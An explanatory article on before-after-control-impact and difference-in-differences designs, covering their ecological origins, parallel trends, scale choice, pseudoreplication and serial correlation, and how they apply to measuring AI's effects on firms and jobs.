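# Measuring the societal effects of AI with before-after-control-impact designs

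## What a before-after-control-impact design is and how its result is calculated

A before-after-control-impact (BACI) design is a method for estimating the effect of an event. A researcher measures a group of units that the event reaches (the impact group) and a comparable group that it does not reach (the control group), both before and after the event, and compares the changes in the two groups. A unit can be a stretch of river, a firm, an occupation, a website or a country. Ecologists developed the design in the 1970s and 1980s to assess how power plants and waste discharges affected nearby animals. Economists call the same calculation difference-in-differences.

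The method suits studies of how an AI system affects a hospital, call centre or ministry that starts using it. Researchers who cannot run an experiment often compare figures from before and after the launch. Wilder and Zhou (2025) call for better evaluations in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, and give the example of an organisation whose results were already improving when it introduced a new system. Its average result is better after the launch than before, so the simple comparison suggests that the system helped. But the results would have been better still if the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, so by that measure the system did harm.

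The counterfactual is what would have happened to the impact group without the event. Nobody can observe it, so every design for measuring an effect uses a substitute, and some substitutes are more believable than others.

### Four designs and one reservoir

Schwarz (2025), in *Design and Analysis of BACI Studies*, gives a simple example. A company builds an industrial plant that discharges into a reservoir. The fish in the reservoir weigh 2.0 kg on average before construction and 2.1 kg afterwards. Over the same period, the average in a control lake with no plant rises from 1.8 kg to 2.0 kg. The investigator's conclusion about the plant depends on which of these four averages were collected.

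| Design | Numbers needed | Calculation | Estimated effect | What must hold for the estimate to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After only | Reservoir after | none possible | none | The investigator already knows what the fish would have weighed |
| Before-after | Reservoir before and after | 2.1 − 2.0 | +0.1 kg | Without the plant, fish weight would have stayed the same |
| Control-impact | Reservoir and control lake, both after | 2.1 − 2.0 | +0.1 kg | Without the plant, both lakes would have had equally heavy fish |
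| BACI | All four | (2.1 − 2.0) − (2.0 − 1.8) | −0.1 kg | Without the plant, fish in both lakes would have gained the same weight |

An investigator with all four numbers would conclude that the plant harmed the fish, whereas one with only the before-after figures or only the control-impact figures would conclude that it helped them.

The control lake's fish gained 0.2 kg with no plant nearby, perhaps because the climate was changing. If the reservoir's fish would have gained the same amount without the plant, the plant's effect was −0.1 kg. The before-after estimate adds this background growth to the plant's effect, giving −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1 kg. The control-impact estimate instead adds the starting difference between the two sites. The reservoir's fish were already 0.2 kg heavier, so this estimate is also +0.1 kg, though the two errors are equal only by coincidence. The BACI calculation subtracts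 both the background growth and the starting difference.

A randomised trial deals with the starting gap by assigning units to the impact and control groups at random. With enough units, this leaves no systematic difference between the groups at the start, so researchers can simply subtract the control group's result after the event from the impact group's. This is the same subtraction as in a control-impact design, but random assignment makes it trustworthy. Wilder and Zhou point out that when an AI tool serves a whole hospital or school, researchers often cannot confine it to some of the people there and have to randomise hospitals or schools instead. For many effects on society, researchers cannot randomise at all. The BACI design is for these cases, such as when a company releases a chatbot to the public and nobody can choose which occupations will take it up.

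### Where the design came from

The ecologist Roger Green listed the requirements for an "optimal" impact study in *Optimal Impact Study Design and Analysis* (Green, 1978). The impact must not have happened yet, and the investigator must know what kind of impact is coming, when and where. The samples must yield both biological and environmental measurements, and there must be a similar area, out of the impact's reach, to serve as a control. The hypothesis to test was that any change in the impact area does not differ from the change in the control area. In *Sampling Design and Statistical Methods for Environmental Biologists*, Green (1979) put this design first in a series of cases. Green treated separately, and classed as suboptimal, the before-after design, in which investigators infer an impact from change over time alone, and the control-impact design, in which they infer it from differences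 between places alone.

The name came a few years later, from Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, which used a power plant on the open coast as its example. They thought Green's version had a serious flaw because it allowed a single sampling date before the impact and a single one after. The difference in size between two populations changes all the time for reasons unrelated to a power plant. An investigator who takes a hundred samples on one day can see how patchy the animals were that day, but not how much the difference between the two sites varies from month to month. Without knowing that, the investigator can't judge whether a change in the difference is unusual.

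Their remedy was to sample both sites at the same moments, many times before start-up and many times after. Each date then contributes one number, the difference between the impact site and the control site, and the investigator tests whether the average difference shifted once the plant was running. They called this a BACI design, and noted that the acronym leaves out the simultaneous sampling, which they considered important: a storm or a warm year that hits both sites alike disappears when the investigator takes the difference. (They were also answering the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, who held that no statistical test could rescue a study with one site of each kind.)

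### The formula and the regression

The result of a BACI study is a single number, the BACI contrast:

BACI contrast = (impact after − impact before) − (control after − control before)

The same four terms can be rearranged as (impact after − control after) − (impact before − control before), which is the change in the gap between the groups. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker used this form. The contrast also compares the observed result with an explicit counterfactual. The reservoir's fish started at 2.0 kg and the control lake's fish gained 0.2 kg, so without the impact the reservoir's fish would be expected to reach 2.2 kg. They reached 2.1 kg, so the contrast is −0.1 kg.

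In practice researchers usually get the number from a regression:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × Impact + b₂ × After + b₃ × (Impact × After) + error

Y is the measurement. "Impact" equals 1 for units in the impact group and 0 for the control group, and "After" equals 1 for measurements after the event and 0 for those before it. Substituting the ones and zeros shows what each coefficient means. For the control lake before the plant, every term but b₀ is zero, so b₀ = 1.8. For the reservoir before the plant, b₀ + b₁ = 2.0, so b₁, the starting gap, is 0.2. For the control lake afterwards, b₀ + b₂ = 2.0, so b₂, the background change, is also 0.2. For the reservoir afterwards, all four terms remain and 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + b₃ = 2.1, so b₃, the BACI contrast, is −0.1. Statisticians call the product term the group-by-period interaction, and testing for an impact means testing whether b₃ differs from zero.

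The regression is useful because it gives a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Schwarz works through an example using the logarithms of crab counts from small marked plots on two beaches, one near a power plant's cooling-water outlet and the other a control. Between the two periods, the log count fell by 0.103 on the control beach and by 0.270 on the plant's beach. The contrast is −0.167, or about 15 per cent fewer crabs than if the plant's beach had followed the control. Its standard error is 0.123, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.429 to +0.095, or from 35 per cent fewer crabs to 10 per cent more.

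The result was not significant (p = 0.19), but that doesn't show the plant is harmless. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is small or that the study is too noisy to find a large one, so Schwarz advises looking at the estimate and its interval. Only someone who knows crabs can say whether a loss of the estimated size would matter. The interval here is wide enough that serious damage remains possible. It also applies only to these two beaches, since the plots on one beach are not separate tests of the plant. Schwarz also warns that software may print the contrast with its sign reversed, depending on the order in which it sorts the groups, so it helps to check the sign against the four averages.

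"BACI" refers to how data are collected, and "difference-in-differences" to one way of analysing them. As Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, researchers can also analyse the same data by covariance adjustment, which puts the earlier measurement into the regression as a predictor of the later one. Unlike difference-in-differences, this method assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both who is exposed and how they fare.

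### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels. For example, the reservoir's fish can be heavier than the control lake's by any amount, as long as that difference would have stayed the same without the event.

The crab example shows how much the choice of control matters. Schwarz also has data from a second control beach, where the log count fell by 0.198. Using that beach alone as the control shrinks the contrast from −0.167 to about −0.072. The two control beaches are in the same inlet, but one gives an estimate more than twice the other, so they cannot both correctly represent what would have happened beside the plant otherwise.

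Data from before the event can partly test this assumption. If the two groups were already moving apart or together, there is a pre-trend, and the assumption is doubtful. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues describe a marine worm near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California. The difference in its numbers between the impact site and the control site was already falling over the 30 months before start-up. If the fall had continued, a before-after comparison of the differences would have found an "effect" even if the plant had none. An analyst could subtract the trend, but would have to guess how it would have continued, so Stewart-Oaten and colleagues thought it safer to leave the species out.

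Economists have been more willing to work with imperfect trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of recent econometrics research, describes methods that require parallel trends only among units with similar characteristics, tests for violations before the event, and sensitivity analyses that show how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed in certain ways. None of these methods can prove the assumption, because it concerns the period after the event, and two groups that moved together for years can diverge for an unrelated reason in the same month as the event.

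That last possibility is the hardest to rule out. Stewart-Oaten and his colleagues concede that a large, lasting disturbance that affects only one site and begins at about the time of start-up would be very difficult to detect from the data. They thought this unlikely for their stretch of ocean, but it is more plausible in an organisation. A firm that installs an AI assistant may well reorganise the department in the same quarter, and subtraction cannot separate the effects of the two changes, so the investigator has to know the site's history. Wilder and Zhou ask that any study of this kind report at least the trend in outcomes before deployment and any change in who the system was serving, so that readers can judge how much else was going on.

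### Raw numbers or logarithms

A second, less obvious weakness of parallel trends is that "the same amount" can mean either the same number of units or the same percentage.

Schwarz recommends taking logarithms first. One reason is that the result then does not depend on the unit of measurement. A gain from 2.0 to 2.1 kg is 0.1 in kilograms and 100 in grams, but the difference in logs is 0.049 either way, or about 5 per cent. In the fish example, the control lake's gain is 0.105 in logs, so the BACI contrast is 0.049 − 0.105 = −0.056 (−0.0566 before rounding). The reservoir's fish ended up about 5.5 per cent lighter than if they had grown in the same proportion as the control lake's. The contrast in raw units was −0.1 kg, so it is negative on both scales, which indicates that the plant did harm.

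Comparing absolute changes and comparing percentage changes can give different results. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to one of its two call centres. The centre with the assistant goes from resolving 100 cases a day to resolving 110, while the other goes from 50 to 56. The centre with the assistant has the larger absolute increase (10 cases against 6) but the smaller percentage increase (10% against 12%).

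| Scale | Exposed centre | Control centre | BACI contrast | Implied counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | +10 | +6 | +4 | 106 cases a day |
| Logarithms | +0.095 | +0.113 | −0.018 | 112 cases a day |

The estimated effect of the assistant is a gain of four cases a day in raw numbers but a loss of about 1.8 per cent of output in logs. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what the exposed centre, which reached 110 cases a day, would have done without the assistant. The raw calculation assumes it would have reached 106, by adding six cases as the control centre did. The log calculation assumes it would have reached 112, by growing 12 per cent as the control centre did. Trends that are parallel on one scale are not parallel on the other unless the groups start at the same level or there is no background change.

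Roth and Sant'Anna (2023), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form*, worked out when the choice of scale stops mattering. Parallel trends holds on every scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order if, and essentially only if, the population splits into a part where exposure is as good as random and a part where the distribution of outcomes without the event would not have changed over time. A randomised trial meets this condition, as does a setting where nothing but the event would change outcomes. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, most uses of the method fit neither case, even approximately. A researcher who reports a contrast should therefore justify its scale.

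The choice between raw numbers and logs should depend on how background forces affect the outcome. If a good season raises both populations by a third, the raw difference between them grows, and it shrinks again in a bad season, but the difference in logs stays the same. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues thought most environmental influences worked roughly this way and suggested trying logs first. If a background force adds the same number of units everywhere, raw numbers are the right choice.

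The next step is to check the choice between raw numbers and logs using only the measurements from before the event, which the event cannot have affected. Suppose the two call centres resolved 90 and 45 cases a day a year before the assistant arrived, and 100 and 50 by the time it arrived. The gap grew from 45 to 50 but the ratio stayed at two to one, which favours logs and the more pessimistic estimate of the assistant's effect. If the earlier figures had been 95 and 45, the gap would have stayed at 50 while the ratio fell, and raw numbers would be the better choice.

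The formal version of this check is a test devised by the statistician John Tukey. For two sites, it amounts to plotting the difference between them against their average and checking for a slope. The San Onofre study had nine years of counts of a small arthropod from before the plant started up. In the raw counts, the difference between the sites grew with the number of animals (P < 0.0001). After the investigators took the logarithm of the count plus one (adding one because zero has no logarithm), the slope was no longer significant (P about 0.16). They later tested for a plant effect on that scale.

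Logs are unsuitable for outcomes without a natural zero. Schwarz makes an exception for temperature because 10°C is not twice as hot as 5°C, and the same applies to IQ scores. It would also apply to a survey rating of trust in the news from one to seven.

Researchers should also register the scale of a BACI contrast in advance, because a researcher who tries both scales after seeing the results can pick the sign of the effect. Wilder and Zhou want researchers who run trials of AI systems to register in advance how they will estimate the effect, so that nobody can search the results for a number they like. If the two scales disagree on the sign and the earlier data can't settle which to use, the direction of the effect is unknown.

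### What the simpler designs cost

Researchers in many fields skip either the controls or the "before" measurements. Christie and colleagues classified 4,260 studies of conservation measures and, from 32 systematic reviews, 1,009 studies of social programmes. Randomised and BACI designs together made up 23 per cent of the conservation studies and, averaged over the reviews, 36 per cent of the social ones. BACI is close to absent in some fields. *Evidence of the impacts of metal mining*, a survey of research on Arctic and boreal regions, counted six BACI studies among 585 articles, and 396 that compared impacted samples with controls.

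To find out what is lost by using a simpler design, Christie's team asked researchers who had published BACI studies for their raw data. They obtained 49 datasets with 1,036 "responses", each a measurement of one species, such as its density. The team could estimate the same effect several ways from the same fieldwork, because removing the control sites from a BACI dataset leaves a before-after study and removing the earlier period leaves a control-impact study.

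In the datasets without randomisation, the before-after estimate had the opposite sign to the difference-in-differences estimate in 25 per cent of responses, and the control-impact estimate did in 30 per cent. Reversals like the one in the fish example are common, but in nearly all of them at least one of the two estimates was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Disagreement between designs does not by itself show which one is wrong, so the team fitted a statistical model in which each estimate is the sum of the true effect, the design's bias, and noise. In the model, each design's bias varies around zero from one response to the next, and the spread measures how large that bias tends to be.

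| | Datasets without randomisation | Randomised datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of bias, before-after | 0.645 | 0.773 |
| Spread of bias, control-impact | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| Spread of bias, BACI with covariance adjustment | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Spread of bias, BACI with difference-in-differences | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Spread of the true effects | 0.700 | 0.746 |

The typical bias of the before-after design is nearly as large as the typical true effect, so a before-after study of these systems gives very little information about what the impact did. This is the firmest result in the table because it also appears in the randomised datasets, where comparison with a randomly chosen control group gives a benchmark that is unbiased in theory.

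The ranking of BACI above control-impact is less certain. The datasets without randomisation have no such benchmark, and according to the paper, the model's assumption that biases average out to zero cannot be verified. Any flaw that control-impact and BACI share, such as a control site that the impact had reached unnoticed, could be mistaken for part of the true effect. Another caveat in the paper is that ecologists may choose BACI where they expect background differences to cause problems, in which case the table exaggerates how badly the simpler designs do elsewhere.

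*Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses* (Christie, Amano and colleagues, 2019) earlier tested the designs on simulated populations that underwent a sudden change of known size. The sizes of the changes and of the starting gaps came from 47 real datasets. A design succeeded in a run if its estimate had the right direction and was within 30 per cent of the true effect. BACI succeeded in at least 66 per cent of runs, before-after in about 22 per cent, control-impact in about 20 per cent and after-only in about 9 per cent. Depending on the number of sites, BACI did 2.9 to 4.2 times as well as before-after and 3.2 to 4.6 times as well as control-impact.

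More data did not close the gap. Going from two sites of each kind to 50 raised BACI's success rate by 27 percentage points and that of the before-after design by 0.2. Adding sites reduces chance error, so a before-after study with many sites gives a more precise but still wrong estimate. This matters for studies of AI, where usage logs can run to millions of records.

The simulation favors BACI in one respect. It defines the true effect as the change at the impact sites minus the change at the control sites, which is the BACI contrast. Parallel trends therefore held by construction, but they are not guaranteed in a real study.

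The simulation also shows a drawback of BACI, its lower precision. A BACI contrast contains the chance errors of four averages, while a before-after estimate contains those of only two. If the four averages are independent and equally noisy, the contrast's standard error is about 1.4 times as large (the square root of two). With only two impact sites and two control sites, about 45 per cent of the simulated BACI studies produced a confidence interval that included zero, though only about 1 per cent clearly indicated an effect in the wrong direction.

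## Pseudoreplication: why millions of records can amount to one comparison

A BACI study becomes more precise as it gains units, provided the units are independent. Extra measurements from the same few units help much less, and an analyst who counts each one as a separate test of the effect will report a standard error that is far too small. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Studies of AI are prone to it because a payroll processor or a platform can supply records on millions of people who fall into only a few groups with different exposure to AI.

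### Two spots on a lake bed

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term and explained it with bags of leaves. An ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds under one metre of lake water and under ten, and puts eight bags at a single spot at each depth. A month later, a significance test finds a difference. The test is valid, but it only shows that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and the eight bags at each spot don't show whether they would. To compare depths, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several places at each depth.

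Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of 176 field experiments published since 1960, and in 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics.

Pooling individuals from several sites is a less obvious form of the same error. Hurlbert made up an example in which a researcher tests whether foxes alter the sex ratio of voles, using two plots that foxes can enter and two that they can't. Males make up 63 and 56 per cent of the catch in one pair of plots, and 60 and 43 per cent in the other. The plot with 43 per cent yields 227 voles, while the other three yield between 16 and 35 each. If the researcher pools the animals in each pair, the difference is 61 per cent against 44 per cent, which is statistically significant. The plain averages of the plots are 59.5 and 51.5 per cent, and a t test on the four plots shows no significant difference. Pooling changed the experimental unit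 from the plot to the vole, so one unusual plot created an apparent effect of foxes. Pooling a million workers from a few occupations likewise changes the unit from the occupation to the worker.

Hurlbert applied this reasoning to Green's design, which has one sampling date before the impact and one after. The test assumes parallel trends, which Hurlbert thought unreasonable, since the true difference between two similar stretches of river, ponds or fields changes all the time. With enough samples, the test will detect a change that would have happened without the impact.

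He advised anyone with a single impact site to publish graphs and tables of the averages and their variability, and to leave out significance tests. He admired the deforestation experiment at Hubbard Brook and the Canadian experiments in which ecologists fertilised whole lakes. These experiments had no replicates, and they convinced people almost entirely without tests.

### The 1986 reply: dates as replicates

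Stewart-Oaten and colleagues answered Hurlbert by separating two kinds of error.

Seasons, currents and the presence of a power plant determine the average number of animals at a site, which changes smoothly over time. The actual population fluctuates around that average because of births, deaths, storms and passing shoals of fish. Investigators can't observe either one directly, so they estimate the population from samples. Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the actual population, and process error is the difference between the actual population and its underlying average.

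A plant that harms the animals shifts the smooth line. To detect that shift, an investigator has to know how far the jagged line usually strays from the smooth one. The investigator can't learn this from samples taken on one day, however many there are, so Stewart-Oaten and colleagues called observations from one date before and one date after "useless" for assessing impact unless other information supports them. They added that Hurlbert's graphs would have the same defect, because drawing a conclusion from a graph requires all the assumptions of the statistical test, and these usually aren't written down for the reader.

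Their design reduces each date to one difference between the sites, so a study with twelve dates before start-up and twelve after yields 24 numbers, however many animals the divers counted. A t test compares the first twelve differences with the last twelve. The variation in these differences from date to date includes both kinds of error, so it is the right measure for judging the shift.

Hurlbert had objected to using dates as replicates because successive samples from one site are correlated. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues replied that only the differences between the two sites need to be independent. A storm that lowers counts at both sites for months makes each site's series correlated, but its effect largely cancels when one series is subtracted from the other. Serious problems come only from events that are large, long-lasting and confined to one site. They thought such events were rare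 on an open coast, where water and animals mix.

Lakes vary more independently of one another than sites along an open coast do. *Assessing Effects of Unreplicated Perturbations* (Stewart-Oaten, Bence and Osenberg, 1992) cites a ten-year study of sunfish in eight lakes, in which half of the interpretable variation in growth came from individual lakes having their own good and bad years. Firms are probably more like lakes than open coast, since a lost contract can depress one firm for years while a similar firm nearby does well.

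The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Hurlbert objected that nobody had assigned the discharge to a site at random. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues answered that an impact assessment concerns one plant in one place. Even if the power company had picked the only site that its plant could not harm, a finding of no harm would still be correct for that site. Researchers would need many sites, chosen at random, to learn what such plants do in general. Similarly, a hospital that introduces an AI system can use repeated measurements to learn what happened to its own patients, but researchers would need data from many hospitals to learn how the system affects hospitals in general.

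### Several control sites

Underwood, another ecologist, thought the reply did not go far enough. A change in the difference between two sites can come from either site, and with one control an investigator can't see how far two undisturbed sites drift apart. In *On beyond BACI* (1994), he called any conclusion from a single control location "illogical". He recommended asymmetrical designs, which compare one impact location with several controls. The investigator infers an impact if the impact location changed by more than the variation among the controls would explain.

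In Schwarz's crab example, the beach near the plant did worse than the average of the two control beaches by about 0.12 on the log scale, but the controls differ from each other by 0.095. If the plant's beach would otherwise have varied as the controls do, the standard error of the 0.12 is about 0.08. With only two controls to estimate that standard error from, the p-value is about 0.38. It was 0.19 with one control beach and a standard error that ignored variation between beaches.

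Terlizzi, Benedetti-Cecchi and colleagues (2005), in *Multivariate and univariate asymmetrical analyses in environmental impact assessment*, used such a design to study a sewage outfall in southern Italy. They photographed the algae and sessile animals on the seabed at the outfall and at three control locations at least 3 km apart. They used 480 photographs, ten from each of three sites per location on each of four dates, to test whether the community at the outfall changed over time differently from the controls. The test estimates background noise from how differently the controls changed over time, which gives six degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about that noise. The outfall community did change differently, but the team had no data from before the outfall opened, and they noted that such designs generally cannot tie a difference to a particular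 cause.

Their rules also allowed them to drop the variation among controls from some tests if it was not significant, and to use the variation among photographs instead. In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, Hurlbert counted this kind of pooling as pseudoreplication and criticised textbooks for recommending it. A non-significant difference among three controls is weak evidence that they are the same.

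Even with several controls, a study can miss a real effect. According to Underwood, power (the chance of detecting such an effect) is generally poor when populations in different locations fluctuate out of step. Underwood's designs are better suited to some impacts that a comparison of averages misses. *Beyond BACI* (1991) introduced them for disturbances that make a population more variable without changing its long-run average.

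Stewart-Oaten and colleagues saw a control as a way to estimate how the impact site would have changed over time without the impact, not as a sample from a population of places. A single nearby site is enough for this if it changes in step with the impact site. This is a fair defence of using one control where years of earlier data show that the two sites changed together. Without such data, only additional controls can show how much the gap between two unexposed units normally varies.

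### Serial correlation

Even a long time series may contain little independent information. If a state's wages are unusually high one year, they will probably be high the next year too. Because of this serial correlation, twenty years of data contain less information than twenty independent observations.

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for evenly spaced sampling dates when each deviation depends only on the one before. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive differences, the t statistic is too large by a factor of about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.2 inflates t by a factor of 1.22, which would not overturn a result with a t of 4. A correlation of 0.5 inflates it by a factor of 1.73, so a t of 2.5 should be about 1.4. A longer series doesn't remove the inflation. In the San Onofre arthropod counts, the differences were still serially correlated (P = 0.03) after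 a log transformation had fixed the scale.

Economists had largely ignored the problem until Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) measured it in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* They took the weekly earnings of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 of the 50 states and a year at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law in that year. They then estimated the law's "effect" on earnings, and repeated this at least 200 times with new imaginary laws. A sound method should find an effect significant at the 5 per cent level in about 5 per cent of the runs.

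| How the researchers computed the standard error | States | Runs with a significant "effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman independent | 50 | 67.5% |
| Clustered by state and year | 50 | 44% |
| Simple model of serial correlation | 50 | 24% |
| Clustered by state | 50 | 6.3% |
| Clustered by state | 6 | 11.5% |
| One average before and one after for each state | 50 | 5.3% |
| One average before and one after for each state | 6 | 6.8% |

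Clustering standard errors allows for any correlation between observations in the same cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. Clustering by state-year accounts for a shock that hits all the women in Ohio in 1990, but it treats Ohio in 1990 and Ohio in 1991 as unrelated. Clustering by state also allows for correlation between years, and works well with 50 states. It works less well with six, because six clusters give a less reliable estimate of how much clusters vary.

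Averaging each state's data into one number before the law and one after it was reliable even with few states, because the analyst could estimate the background noise from the spread of the states' changes. With only one state on each side there is no such spread, so one date before and one after are useless, and the analyst has to estimate the noise from many separate dates.

Averaging subsamples often loses little information. Schwarz analyses counts of invertebrates from one stream over ten years, five before a hydroelectric plant opened and five after, with three to five sampling squares a year. This is a before-after comparison with no control site, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same as in a before-after-control-impact design. The ten yearly averages give a p-value of 0.044. A model that uses all 45 squares and correctly treats them as subsamples within years gives 0.048.

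These corrections show how little information the data contained. When Bertrand and colleagues added a real 2 per cent effect to the wages, tests on the before-and-after averages detected it in 16 per cent of runs with 50 states. With ten states, they detected it in 6.5 per cent of runs, barely more often than they gave a false positive. The team also reviewed 92 difference-in-differences papers from six economics journals and found that 65 had a potential serial correlation problem, which five of them had tried to correct.

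Researchers can also check a single study with placebo tests. In a placebo test on units, they treat each control unit in turn as the exposed one, compute its contrast, and see where the real contrast ranks. With 19 controls and one exposed unit, the most extreme rank would occur by chance one time in 20, so p cannot fall below 0.05. With four controls, the minimum is 0.2. In a placebo test on dates, researchers move the event to earlier dates when nothing happened.

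Moving the event keeps the data in order. Shuffling individual dates between "before" and "after" breaks up runs of good and bad months, which hides the serial correlation that the test needs to account for. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues simulated such a shuffling test in 1992 with fifteen dates in each period. Even at a nominal 1 per cent level, it gave false positives more than 5 per cent of the time once the correlation passed about 0.3. Placebo dates are also limited because neighbouring ones share most of their data, so forty imaginary release dates in a four-year series amount to far fewer than forty independent trials.

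### What another million records is worth

A formula shows how much each kind of data contributes. Suppose the impact group has k_I units and the control group k_C. Researchers observe each unit in T_B periods before the event and T_A periods after it, with n people per unit in each period. People within a unit differ from one another with a standard deviation of s_e. The unit's own average drifts from period to period with a standard deviation of s_u, after subtracting permanent differences between units and changes common to all of them. These are the sampling error and the process error again. Then

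variance of the BACI contrast = (1/k_I + 1/k_C) × (1/T_B + 1/T_A) × (s_u² + s_e²/n)

and the standard error is its square root. The last bracket is the variance of one unit's average in one period. Averaging over k units and T periods divides it by k × T, and adding the variances of the four averages in the contrast gives the first two brackets.

Only s_e² is divided by n. Suppose s_e is 1 and s_u is 0.05, so a unit's average typically drifts by a twentieth of the spread between people. With one unit in each group and one period on each side of the event, the first two brackets multiply to 4.

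| Units in each group | People per unit and period | Records in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4 million | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 40 million | 0.03 |

Going from a hundred people to a million halves the standard error, but adding more people cannot bring it below 0.10. Above 400 people per unit and period, the unit's drift contributes more to the error than the differences between people do. Four thousand records from twenty units give a more precise estimate than four million records from two units.

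An analyst who treats the four million people as independent will get a standard error of 0.002, which is fifty times too small. The data can't be used to correct it, because s_u can't be estimated with only one unit and one period in each cell. The correct value, 0.10, is known here only because the example specifies the drift.

The formula assumes that drifts are independent between units and between periods, and that people are independent after accounting for their unit's drift. Adding periods therefore helps less when their drifts are correlated. With one unit in each group and twelve months both before and after, the formula gives 0.03. If the drifts in consecutive months have a correlation of 0.5, the true figure is closer to 0.05.

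### Payroll files and release dates

In a study of employment, n can be in the millions, because payroll files such as those of the processing company ADP cover that many workers. But researchers usually assign exposure to AI by occupation, so everyone in an occupation has the same exposure, and k is the number of occupations. Even k may overstate the information available, because programmers, web developers and data analysts often work for the same employers and go through the same hiring freezes. Clustering by occupation allows for correlation within each occupation but assumes that the three occupations are independent of one another.

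Occupations have an advantage over a single power plant because they vary in their degree of exposure. Hurlbert conceded in the later article that his 1984 abstract had been too strict, since some experiments without replicates allow valid tests. If a researcher applies a different amount of fertiliser to each plot, one plot per amount is enough to fit a line through the yields and estimate the error from the scatter around it. A researcher could do the same with forty occupations ranked by exposure, which would give a much better basis for a standard error than two groups of pooled workers.

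But exposure to AI wasn't assigned at random, as fertiliser can be in an experiment. If highly exposed jobs are also more sensitive to interest rates, a rise in rates will tilt the line just as AI would. The simulations by Bertrand and colleagues don't cover this case, because they chose the 25 states with an imaginary law at random, so those states had no other reason to move together.

The public release of a chatbot also reaches all the exposed occupations in the same month. Suppose the exposed and unexposed groups each have their own group-wide shocks, with a standard deviation of 0.02 per period. With one period before and one after, these shocks alone contribute 0.04 to the standard error, however many occupations and workers the file contains. This is more than the 0.03 in the last row of the table. Longer series reduce the contribution of shocks that pass quickly, but a lasting shock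 that begins near the release date stays in the estimate at full size.

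## Choosing a control group when AI spreads everywhere

A control group removes a shock from the estimate only if the same shock hits the control group too. So Stewart-Oaten and colleagues' rule was to choose a control site far enough from the discharge to be largely beyond its influence, but close enough for the same weather to affect both sites.

A pair of sites can still be usable when a shock hits one harder than the other. If the control site lies nearer the mouth of a creek, run-off from heavy rain will affect it more, and the investigator can correct for this by adding the creek's flow to the regression. Someone comparing two occupations could likewise add interest rates if one occupation is more sensitive to them.

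On a coast, a discharge thins out over a few kilometres and a storm does not, so a control site can be far enough away to escape the discharge and still get the same weather. AI doesn't thin out with distance. The firms that most resemble an adopting firm are its competitors, which hear the same sales pitches, hire from the same pool of workers and serve the same customers. A firm similar enough to face the same outside influences as the adopter is therefore usually exposed to AI too. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues said their procedure works only where a suitable control area exists, and it is often doubtful that one exists for AI.

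### Four candidates

| Candidate control | Does it share the same weather? | Is it beyond AI's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Less-exposed occupations | Partly: same economy, but different sensitivity to interest rates and demand | No: people in them use AI too, and displaced workers move into them |
| Firms that have not adopted AI | Often, if they are in the same industry and region | Partly: they gain or lose customers to the adopters |
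| Countries or languages without access | Rarely | Mostly, though people get round blocks |
| People on a waiting list | Yes | Only until their turn comes, and they can use a rival product |

Less-exposed occupations are the easiest control group to find, since researchers can rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. But the occupations at the bottom of the ranking make odd comparisons. Roofers rarely need AI, for example, but their employment depends on house building, which has little bearing on demand for programmers. Occupations higher in the ranking are more like programming, but they include people who use AI themselves. Comparing users with non-users within one occupation also works only for a limited time, and in Danish data the non-users stopped being a credible comparison.

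Countries without access have the opposite problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was not accessible. None of them is a good guide to what would have happened to office workers in Milan or Chicago without it. Projects in a different programming language can sometimes serve as a closer control group. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models* reviews an earlier comparison of Python and R projects before and after GitHub upgraded its Copilot assistant in June 2022.

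*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticizes that comparison for tracking projects rather than developers, since the people working on a project can change between the two periods.

Non-adopting firms often share the adopters' industry, region and customers. Their weakness is that they chose not to adopt.

### Self-selection

Firms and people self-select into using AI, often for reasons that also affect the outcome. A BACI contrast subtracts any permanent difference between adopters and non-adopters, but not a difference in how their outcomes would have changed without AI.

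Suppose expanding firms buy an AI assistant and other firms do not. The adopters would have added 6 per cent to their staff over the year without it, while the non-adopters add 1 per cent. The assistant lowers the adopters' growth by two points, to 4 per cent. The contrast is 4 − 1 = +3 points, so a tool that reduced employment appears to have increased it. If firms in decline had bought it to save money, the error would have the opposite sign.

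A pre-trend will expose some of this, but not a firm that bought the assistant because it had just won a large contract.

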